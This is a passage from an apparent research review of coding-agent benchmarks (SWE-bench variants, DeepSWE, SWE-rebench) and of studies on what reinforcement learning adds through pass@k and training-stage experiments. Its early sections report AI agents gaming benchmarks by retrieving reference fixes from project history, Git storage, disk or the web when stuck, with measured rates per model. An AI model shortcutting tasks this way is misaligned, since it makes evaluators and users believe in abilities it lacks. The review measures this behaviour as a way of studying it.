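| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open environment but by only 6.0 in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two models depended on access to history and the web. These measured results follow the same pattern as the recall example, except that the newer model looked up more answers instead of remembering more.

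Composer 2.5 has the same problem. Its open score is 5.5 points above the 73.7% that Cursor reported for Composer 2, but that score drops 7.5 points when the environment is sealed. Without a sealed score for Composer 2, we can't tell whether the extra training made the model better at fixing these bugs. Sealing the environment lowered Composer 2.5's SWE-Bench Pro score even more, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Jain no longer treats its standard score on that benchmark as reliable.

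Other measurements vary widely. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that project history alone inflated scores on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9%. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Daniel Vaughan, 2026) reports that one of the top models lost 21.48 points on a repaired version of the benchmark.

#### Which models try

In a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, James Shi, an engineer at the data company Datacurve, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix from project history in 25% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 18%. Gemini models averaged about 1%, and Shi's team saw no cases among GPT models. He didn't break these figures down by benchmark or say how many attempts they cover.

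This measure counts only searches of project history, so a model with a low rate may still look up answers elsewhere. Adams and colleagues cite an attempt in which GPT-5.4 searched the web for the solution to a Terminal-Bench task. Frequent searches also don't necessarily raise a model's score much. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on each of Jain's two benchmarks when the environment was sealed.

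Whether a model looks up the fix depends on the set-up as well as the model. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in most of its successful attempts in Jain's study, but it showed no clear sign of looking for one in Gui's sealed environment, where the tasks and instructions were different. Jain also found that the model tried to look up fixes more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

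In Gui's study, the other models typically began with an honest attempt. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history, then Git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk. More models tended to try this on harder tasks, so lookups may be most common on the tasks where a new success would look most like a new ability. Gui didn't test any GPT or Qwen models, and he counted reproducing a memorised fix as honest work.

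### Tests that reject good patches and accept bad ones

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was faulty tests. The company audited 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the issue description, and 5.1% had other problems.

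One of the faulty tasks asks the agent to make a diagram tool in the Python project Pylint read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Running its own tests wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because nothing in the issue or the existing code requires that name.

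Memory is especially useful on such tasks. OpenAI considers the 59.4%, which is 82 tasks or about 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. Yet Digital Applied (2026) lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That score leaves 25 failures, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82. A strong model can sometimes guess a name from a project's conventions, but it is hard to see how it could do so this often without having seen or found some of the fixes.

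Tests can also be too weak. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests and found that about one in five "solved" patches was wrong. In a sample of 100 such patches, 46% had faulty logic and 29% fixed the main case but missed related ones.

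Weak tests can hide the kind of improvement that developers report. If an agent learns to check edge cases that the hidden tests don't cover, its patches get better but its score stays the same.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. By then, the best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

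### What the remedies control

#### Sealed environments

Sealing the environment is the easiest remedy for outsiders to check, because they can run the same public tasks themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes one such set-up, with no network access and no project history from after the issue. But the agent also loses legitimate help, such as online documentation.

Sealing does not stop a model from writing code it remembers. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) removed later history from the projects, then ran three open models with and without network access. Three judge models looked for shortcuts in the transcripts, including code written from memory. With the network off, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still used a shortcut successfully in 34.0% of its attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual. Most of these presumably involved memory, since few other shortcuts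 remained.

The researchers also told the models to work out the solution independently. With the network off, the share of Qwen's attempts that used a shortcut and passed fell from 26.3% to 6.6% under this instruction, while its overall score rose slightly, from 76.9% to 79.0%. Qwen may not have needed its memory on those tasks, or it may have kept using remembered fixes without mentioning them, which a judge reading the transcript could easily miss. The three models being tested also served as the judges, although human reviewers agreed with them on 87.8% of the Qwen attempts that the humans checked.

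#### Fresh tasks

SWE-rebench, run by a team at the cloud company Nebius, keeps collecting new GitHub issues and flags results on issues that predate the model. A model can't have memorised a fix that didn't exist when its training data ended, though it may still have been trained on the project's older code. The team runs every model itself, five times, in the same simple harness. This prevents developers from tuning the set-up to their own model, but outsiders have to rely on the team's runs.

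Scores from different months aren't comparable because the tasks change. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 tasks in the January 2026 set, according to AI Radar, and 65.3% in the February set, according to AI Productivity, but the team had also removed an 80-step limit and a worked demonstration. With 48 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points. The changing tasks are less of a problem for measuring the effect of reinforcement learning, because a developer can run the starting model and the trained model on the same month's set.

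Automatic collection also lets in faulty tasks. The SWE-rebench team says not every task is guaranteed to be solvable, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) labels problems such as tests that depend on names the issue doesn't give. So the gap between GPT-5.4-mini's 46.8% on Verified and its 17.27% on fresh tasks comes partly from differences in task quality and difficulty.

SWE-rebench is also a poor measure of whether an agent tests its work unprompted, because its published prompt includes instructions to reproduce the bug with a script, rerun it after the fix, think about edge cases and run existing tests.

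#### Private and original tasks

Private tasks such as those in CursorBench protect against models recalling or looking up solutions, but outsiders can't rerun them. Even Epoch AI, which tracks many benchmarks, takes its CursorBench scores from Cursor's own leaderboard. Differences between a model's private and public scores are also hard to interpret, because outsiders can't check whether the private tasks are harder.

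Datacurve instead pays experienced open-source developers to write new tasks. Its DeepSWE benchmark has 113 tasks from 91 projects. No task had a merged fix when it was written, and the tests are meant to check behaviour without requiring particular internal names. Datacurve publishes the tasks and reference solutions, so anyone can check a score, but future models may train on them. Shi also says finding bugs and restructuring code are underrepresented.

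Ludwig and colleagues ran the same three models on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. In the "restricted" columns, the models were told to work independently and had no network access. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Multilingual, standard | Multilingual, restricted | DeepSWE, standard | DeepSWE, restricted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6 | 73.1 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
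| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 75.0 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6 | 79.0 | 62.2 | 58.7 |

The restrictions lowered the models' scores by 7.5 to 12.7 points on Multilingual but by at most 3.5 on DeepSWE. The models still tried to find answers in more than half of their standard attempts on DeepSWE, but there was usually nothing useful to find. The remaining gap between the two benchmarks probably reflects DeepSWE's harder tasks, since its reference solutions average 668 lines.

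DeepSWE's prompt also neither asks for tests nor discourages them. SWE-Bench Pro tells agents that the tests are already taken care of, and Shi says this line kept even GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 from checking their own work. Without it, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 wrote tests in most of their DeepSWE attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much less often. These models differ in how readily they write tests unprompted, but the comparison can't show which stage of training caused the difference.

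## Repeated-sampling experiments on what reinforcement learning adds

Clean tasks rule out leaked answers, but a gain on them can still reflect either a new ability or greater reliability. To find out which, researchers have let models attempt each task dozens or hundreds of times before and after reinforcement learning. On single-turn tasks, the starting model usually catches up with its trained version given enough attempts. On some tasks with many turns, it hasn't caught up within the number of attempts tried so far.

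### The starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They collected models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, added one they had trained on visual problems, and compared each with its starting model. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Each attempt was a single turn, with no tools and no chance to revise.

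With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the starting models matched and then usually outperformed them. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The results were similar on programming problems, where the tests make a lucky guess nearly impossible.

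Two invented problems show how such curves can cross. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 60% and lowers it on the other from 1% to 0.1%. The average pass@1 nearly doubles, from 15.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, both versions are almost certain to solve the first problem, but the chance of solving the second falls from 92% to 23%. GRPO does little to prevent this decline because, at a 1% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 8% of the time and otherwise provides no learning signal.

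Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, and that the trained model's abilities stay within those of the starting model. They also compared which problems each version solved at least once. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME contest, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, another Qwen model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved.

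Finally, they measured how readily the starting model would write the trained model's answers, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{everything before it})\right).$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the starting model as the answers that the starting model is most likely to write. This would be strong evidence if it held widely, but the comparison covers only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

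It is well supported that the starting model catches up. The further claim, that training shrinks the range of problems a model can solve, depends more on the details. These are Qwen2.5-7B's scores, in percent, on held-out mathematics problems during one GRPO run:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

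Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, which lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same problems, three left pass@256 slightly above the starting model's 69.1 and three slightly below. A developer who stops training early or picks another algorithm may therefore lose very little at pass@256.

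By contrast, a model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might also take a model beyond its base model's limits if the model could interact with an environment over many turns, but they didn't test this.

### Guesses, token limits and a few decisions

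A correct answer doesn't prove correct reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore count an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K and argue that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning.

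The objection is fair for contest mathematics, but Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They read the successful answers to the hardest solved problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. At least one answer had sound reasoning for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing also can't explain the programming results.

Token limits cause a different problem, because an answer that runs past the limit scores zero. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. If a model finishes a share $f$ of its attempts and gets a share $a$ of the finished ones right, its pass@1 is $fa$, and the change over training splits into two parts:

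$$\Delta(fa) = \underbrace{\Delta f \cdot a_{\text{after}}}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{before}} \cdot \Delta a}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right. Overall accuracy rises from 42% to 67.5%. Of the 25.5 points gained, 22.5 come from finishing more attempts in time and only 3 from getting more of the finished attempts right.

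Yang then separates out a third part, reach. This is the contribution from problems that the starting model finished in all eight attempts but always got wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped. Across four sets of physics and mathematics problems, reach never added more than 2.1 points. Most of the change came from finishing when the limit was tight, and from reliability when it was generous.

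Yang also examined 121 cases in which the trained model solved a physics problem that its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The starting model solved 87 of these problems when given 56 more attempts at each. Another 22 apparent gains disappeared when Yang generated the answers again, and 9 were only differences in the form of the answer, which left three. Researchers should therefore give the starting model many more attempts before claiming that only the trained model can solve a task.

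Yang's definition excludes a problem from reach if even a single attempt is unfinished, so a new ability on long problems could be counted as an improvement in finishing. The same ambiguity affects coding agents with a step limit, including DeepSWE-Preview, whose validation score counts only the attempts it submits.

Other researchers think the usual training method is at fault. Yang cites work in which much longer training expanded the set of solvable problems, although for ProRL v2, one model from that work, the whole physics gain at its own token limit came from finishing its answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead samples many attempts to find problems at the edge of what the model can solve, then gives limited help from a teacher on a few it never solves. Once some attempts succeed, GRPO has something to reinforce, and pass@256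 rose more consistently than under plain reinforcement learning. The new solutions come partly from the teacher, as in distillation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what the model already does well but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

A small share of token choices can account for most of a gain in accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang from the MACO-RL study) had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 AIME problems. They used the RL-trained version's most likely next token whenever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%, and the answers became nearly twice as long. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright"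 raised accuracy to 13.2%.

With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The hybrid therefore keeps most of the accuracy that training adds while losing less variety, but it has to run both models at every step. The result also shows that changing a few decisions can have far-reaching effects, which matters even more for an agent that makes dozens of decisions in a row.

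### Varying attempts and rounds of interaction

An agent can be limited both in how many attempts it gets and in how often it can use its tools in each one. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) vary both limits in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* Their measure, pass@(k,T), is pass@k with each attempt limited to $T$ rounds of interaction.

The tasks were search questions and involved no coding. The agent could search ten short paragraphs, two of which contained the evidence. In the hardest category, the second search depended on the result of the first. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent first had to find out who directed it.

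Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 problems, one to imitate a model rollout for each problem and the other by GRPO with a reward for the correct answer. They then tested every version on 100 two-step questions, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. Scores are percentages.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
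| Starting model | 36.3 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 77 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.4 | 48.9 | 64.1 | 73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5 | 54.1 | 69.0 | 81 |

The starting model was slightly better with one attempt, but the model trained by reinforcement learning overtook it as attempts were added. This is the reverse of the pattern in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Zhai and colleagues take this result as proof that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do.

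The evidence for that is thin. At 64 attempts, the trained agent had gained five questions and lost one. A sign test looks only at the questions on which two agents differ and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided. For five to one, the answer is

$$p = \frac{2\left[\binom{6}{0}+\binom{6}{1}\right]}{2^6} = \frac{14}{64} \approx 0.22,$$

so chance alone would produce such a split more than a fifth of the time. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. There, reinforcement learning led by nine questions to one, which gives $p = 22/1024 \approx 0.02$.

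On 100 simpler questions, where the two searches don't depend on each other, the trained agent also gained five and lost one. Pooling the two sets gives ten gained and two lost, with a $p$ of about 0.04. That is more encouraging, but pooling after seeing the results overstates the evidence, and Zhai and colleagues' argument depends on the two-step questions in particular. Yue and colleagues' lists of solved problems are no larger. They split four to none and four to one in favour of the starting models, which gives $p$ values of 0.13 and 0.38.

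Zhai and colleagues find that the advantage persists in a bootstrap that repeatedly redraws 64 attempts per question from each agent's observed success rate. But if the starting model failed a question 64 times, its observed rate is zero, so it fails that question in every redraw. The bootstrap doesn't account for the chance that the model can occasionally solve the question. With a true success rate of 1%, it would still fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. The lead was also much smaller shortly before the end of training, when the agent solved 78 questions, one more than the starting model.

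The trained agent's lead doesn't seem to come from deeper interaction either. With one search allowed, it solved 71 questions and the starting model solved 67, the same four-point gap as with five searches. With no searches, the gap was six points. Both agents improved little after two rounds.

Reinforcement learning's lead over supervised fine-tuning is more convincing, but its cause is less clear than the phrase "matched data" suggests. Both copies saw the same problems, but the fine-tuned copy learned from 200 scripted rollouts and the other from about 16,000 of its own attempts. In mathematics, Hou and colleagues found that much of reinforcement learning's advantage disappeared when fine-tuning used as many attempts. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning made the agent's searches far less varied, which limits what it can gain from extra attempts. Over 64 attempts at a question,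 it produced about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

Zhai and colleagues say the gain arises because reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use the more successful of the strategies it already has, while adding few new ones. This explanation is surprisingly close to Yue and colleagues' view. On the five questions that only the trained agent solved, the starting model usually found the first piece of evidence but then failed to use it to form a good second search.

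### Worse next steps, better recovery

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhu from the LinkedIn study) compares Qwen3 models trained with GRPO to their starting models. The trained models stayed ahead on every task as the number of attempts grew, up to 128. In the coding task, the agent submits a complete program, sees how it does on unit tests, and can revise it for up to ten turns. The other tasks include calling tools, querying databases and crossing a frozen lake on a grid.

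The number of turns mattered much more. The following scores, in percent, give the chance of solving a coding problem in eight attempts:

| Turns allowed (share of ten) | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 42.8 | 31.5 |
| 50% | 43.5 | 48.0 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| 75% | 47.3 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 60.8 |
| 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, both trained models did worse than before training. The problems were still solvable under this limit, since every turn is a full submission and a good enough program could pass on the first.

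To find out where the advantage comes from, Zhu and colleagues started both versions of the 4B model from the same states, with the same history. They sampled 16 next programs from each version and scored them by the share of unit tests passed. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of the coding states. During training, the quality of single steps on a fixed set of states gradually declined while the success rate of whole attempts rose.

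The results were different when the models continued from code containing an error. To create these errors, Zhu and colleagues had a smaller model alter the code and kept the altered version if it passed fewer tests. From this code, the trained model wrote a better next program than the starting model 67.3% of the time. When both models continued to the end, the trained model succeeded in 38.5% of cases and the starting model in 22.9%.

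Errors planted by another model may be easier to spot than an agent's own. Zhu and colleagues also examined failed tool calls that occurred naturally in both models' rollouts. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the starting model.

The training didn't reward error recovery itself, so this is one of the best-measured examples of an unrewarded skill in this kind of training. However, the environment automatically returned test results every turn, so the experiment measures how well the agent uses a failed test, not whether it would have run one.

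The weakness under tight limits comes from how the agents were trained, not from reinforcement learning in general. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents with a limit that varied from task to task, between 10% and 100% of the usual number of turns. Trained this way, the 4B model solved 38.1% of the coding problems with a quarter of the turns, more than either version in the table, and 61.2% with all ten. An agent that always has ten turns in training can write a careless first program and still get the same reward by repairing it later.

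#### Plausible steps, improbable rollouts

Zhu and colleagues also examined how likely each model was to produce the other's rollouts on Terminal-Bench. They first scored individual actions by summing the negative log-probabilities of their tokens under the starting model. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the starting model's own. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so the starting model might well have taken most of the trained model's individual actions.

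They then compared the two models on whole rollouts:

$$\text{LLR} = \sum_i \bigl[\log \pi_{\text{trained}}(r_i \mid h_i) - \log \pi_{\text{start}}(r_i \mid h_i)\bigr],$$

where $r_i$ is everything the model writes in turn $i$, including its reasoning, and $h_i$ is the text so far. For successful rollouts by the trained model, this reached about 228. The trained model was therefore about $e^{228}$, or $10^{99}$, times as likely as the starting model to write exactly that text. For the starting model's successful rollouts, the figure was only 26. Longer rollouts have more terms to add up, but a large difference remained when Zhu and colleagues compared rollouts of similar length.

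This helps explain how the perplexity result could hold alongside a large difference over a whole attempt. Perplexity is an average per token, while the log ratio is a sum, so a difference of 0.01 per token is too small to notice in the average but adds up to 200 over 20,000 tokens.

However, the ratio is a poor measure of how much more likely the agent is to succeed. Many different texts count as the same solution, so a preference for one opening word or comment style raises the ratio without making success more likely. Any model also tends to give its own text a higher probability than another model would. The figure of 26 is positive, which means that training made even the starting model's own successful rollouts more likely on average. We would expect this if part of the gain came from reinforcing solutions the starting model could already find.

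### Twenty steps in a row

A simple calculation shows why both camps can be right. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which have to go right, and the starting model gets each one right with probability 0.5. A whole attempt succeeds with probability

$$0.5^{20} \approx 0.00000095,$$

or about once in a million attempts. Now suppose training raises the probability to 0.8 per step:

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.0115.$$

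The trained model succeeds in about 1.15% of attempts, so its chance of at least one success in 64 is $1-(1-0.0115)^{64}$, or about 52%. The starting model would need nearly 800,000 attempts for the same chance. In any experiment a laboratory could afford, only the trained model would appear able to solve the task, even though the starting model gets each step right half the time.

If the task had only one step, the starting model would reach 99.9% within ten attempts, and the two curves would meet almost immediately. This effect of task length fits the results on single-turn problems, where the starting model catches up, and on Zhu and colleagues' longer tasks, where the gap lasts. It doesn't explain the results on two-step search questions, because success rates of 0.25 and 0.64 would also converge within a few attempts.

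The calculation treats steps as independent and mistakes as fatal. In practice, an agent can often repair a mistake. If it gets a step right with probability $p$ and repairs a wrong step with probability $r$, it gets past the step with probability

$$p + (1-p)\,r.$$

If the agent gets a step right the first time with probability $p = 0.5$ and repairs a mistake with probability $r = 0.6$, it completes the step with probability 0.8. Over 20 steps, repairs raise its chance of success from one in a million to one in 87, although its first choices are no better. Zhu and colleagues saw much the same pattern in their coding states. But each repair takes an extra turn, and a successful attempt would contain 7.5 repairs on average. If the harness stopped the agent after 20 turns, it could succeed only by getting every step right the first time, and its chance would fall back to one in a million.

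### What counts as a new ability

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once if it had unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition makes it almost impossible for training to expand the boundary. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

which approaches 1 as $k$ grows whenever $p$ is above zero, however small it is. A language model that samples in the ordinary way gives every possible token some probability. It therefore has some chance of writing any correct patch that fits within its limits, and so does the same model before training. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

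Some experiments exclude the least likely tokens from sampling, which can make the probability of a solution exactly zero. But the boundary between what the agent can and cannot do then depends on the cut-off. Keeping the tokens that cover the top 95% of the probability, instead of 90%, would expand the agent's measured abilities without changing its weights.

A finite experiment also can't distinguish a task that a model can't solve from one it is very unlikely to solve. If a model fails all 64 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 1,024 failures, it could still be as high as 0.3%. More failed attempts lower this limit but never bring it to zero. The same problem applies to the rise in Composer 2's best-of-K score.

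A more useful definition is that an agent has gained an ability if it now solves a task at a worthwhile rate within a stated number of attempts, turns and tokens, and didn't before. By this definition, the agent in the 20-step example gained an ability at 64 attempts but not at ten million. The definition is consistent with both Yue and colleagues' view that the steps were already there and Zhai and colleagues' view that the agent can now do something it couldn't.

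Researchers could also look directly for what training added by taking a successful rollout from the trained agent, running the starting model from each point along it, and measuring how often it takes an adequate next step. With 100 trials at each of 20 steps, this needs 2,000 short trials instead of millions of complete attempts. It covers only one route to the solution, so it underestimates the starting model's overall chance of success, but it shows which steps the starting model tends to fail. If the starting model does reasonably well at every step, training mainly taught it to string them together. If it fails almost every time at one step, that step is the best candidate for something new. Researchers can determine whether the model had met such a step in earlier training only when they control all of its training data, as they do with synthetic tasks.

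An agent could also gain an ability in the practical sense by using an existing habit more often. If it occasionally ran tests before training and now runs them regularly, it may catch mistakes that used to make its attempts fail, and so solve some tasks it didn't solve before.

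## Experiments that vary each training stage separately

Repeated sampling compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, but by then the model has already been through pretraining and usually mid-training and fine-tuning. To find out what reinforcement learning contributes, and how much that contribution depends on the earlier stages, researchers have to add or remove one stage while keeping the rest fixed.

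### Why the credit depends on the order

Suppose a developer trains four versions of one agent and measures the share of tasks that each one solves.

| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| No mid-training | 10% | 15% |
| Mid-training | 20% | 45% |

Someone who starts from the mid-trained agent will credit reinforcement learning with 25 points. Someone who starts from the agent without mid-training will credit it with 5. Mid-training likewise adds 10 points on its own and 30 if reinforcement learning follows. The two stages together add 35 points, of which

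$$45 - 20 - 15 + 10 = 20$$

appear only when the agent gets both. These 20 points don't belong to either stage. Averaging over the two orders gives 15 points to reinforcement learning and 20 to mid-training, but this is just a convention for dividing the total.

Most developers publish no more than two of the four numbers, usually those in the bottom row. The 25-point gain in that row is real, but it doesn't show how the same reinforcement learning would affect another starting model.

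GRPO makes this kind of interaction likely. If a model solves a task in 0.1% of its attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success. If mid-training raises the rate to 5%, about 34% of groups do, so the same reinforcement learning can learn from far more groups.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with and without a warm-up of supervised fine-tuning on composed examples. The task is to predict the result of applying four functions in a row to a string of characters. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. The warm-up reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, with half the total token budget of the run without a warm-up. Reinforcement learning therefore added less than 3 points when it started from the original model and about 10 when it started from the fine-tuned one.

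The interaction can also be negative. If two stages teach the same habit, whichever comes second has little left to add.

### Problems built from graphs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Zhang from those in the earlier studies) controlled all of their models' training data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs whose nodes are quantities and whose links are dependencies between them. A two-operation problem might describe a zoo with two elephants and four more lions than elephants, and ask for the total. The same graph can become a story about schools in a city. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and a program checks every step of the model's solution as well as the answer.

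They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Then they applied GRPO, using 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. Pretraining had already brought pass@128 close to its maximum, which left little room for improvement. On harder problems, the training range mattered. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved only occasionally, also raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems with 15 to 20, which it almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues call the 11-to-14 range the model's "edge of competence", and they found no such gains when the training problems were too easy or far too hard.

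They argue that this reconciles the conflicting findings on pass@k, since the studies that found no new ability used mathematics and coding tasks that pretraining had already covered. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, pass@256 started low enough to leave plenty of room for improvement and still fell. Perhaps too few of the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

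#### How much earlier exposure is enough

In another experiment, the pretraining data included one kind of story at every level of difficulty. It included a second kind only in two-operation problems, and in some runs not at all. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, in problems with up to 20 operations. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skill to those stories. With 1%, it succeeded even on the hardest problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

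Reinforcement learning could build long solutions in a setting where pretraining had covered only the simplest steps, but when pretraining left those steps out, 100,000 samples from that setting couldn't make up for them. For this model, the threshold is between 0.1% and 1% of the pretraining data. It may depend on the number of examples rather than their share, in which case the percentage would be far lower for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

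#### Dividing a fixed budget

Zhang and colleagues also compared mid-training with reinforcement learning at equal cost, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. They estimated the cost of reinforcement learning in training tokens as

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L,$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $r = 6$ the number of attempts at each and $L = 2{,}048$ the length of an attempt. One sample therefore costs as much as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

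The model had the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations when 20% of the budget went to reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, 80% worked better. A mixture also beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems. The best split therefore depends on whether the developer wants reliability on familiar problems or success on unfamiliar ones, which is another reason no single percentage can describe a stage's contribution.

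### Learning to combine two known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by reordering or filtering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function by fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions. The prompts included the function definitions when the model produced these solutions but not during fine-tuning, so the model had to memorise what each name meant.

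The second stage used only the functions' names. One copy of the model trained on single functions with GRPO, and another trained on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems used functions that neither copy had trained on in this stage.

The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of them right, but fewer than 25% of pairs. If combining two functions only required getting each one right, it would have solved about 81% of pairs. The copy that practised pairs solved 64% of them. It also solved about 30% of problems with three functions, up from 5%, and 15% of those with four, up from 1%, although it had never practised anything longer than a pair.

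This is good evidence that the model learned something general about combining functions, but it learned it only partly. A 64% success rate on pairs corresponds to 80% per function, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four if nothing else went wrong.

#### Reward against imitation

As a control, Yuan and colleagues trained a third copy on the same pairs by rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct attempts. This copy solved 15% of pairs and at most 2.6% of problems with three functions. Practice on pairs therefore wasn't enough by itself, and neither was reinforcement learning on single functions.

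It is less clear which part of reinforcement learning made the difference. Rejection fine-tuning discards wrong attempts, whereas GRPO also learns from them. Fine-tuning on the same number of attempts, both right and wrong, as Hou and colleagues did in mathematics, would show whether the reward itself is needed here. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* at least found the same contrast in a different artificial task, rewriting strings of symbols. Rejection fine-tuning improved early and then stopped, while reinforcement learning went on to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

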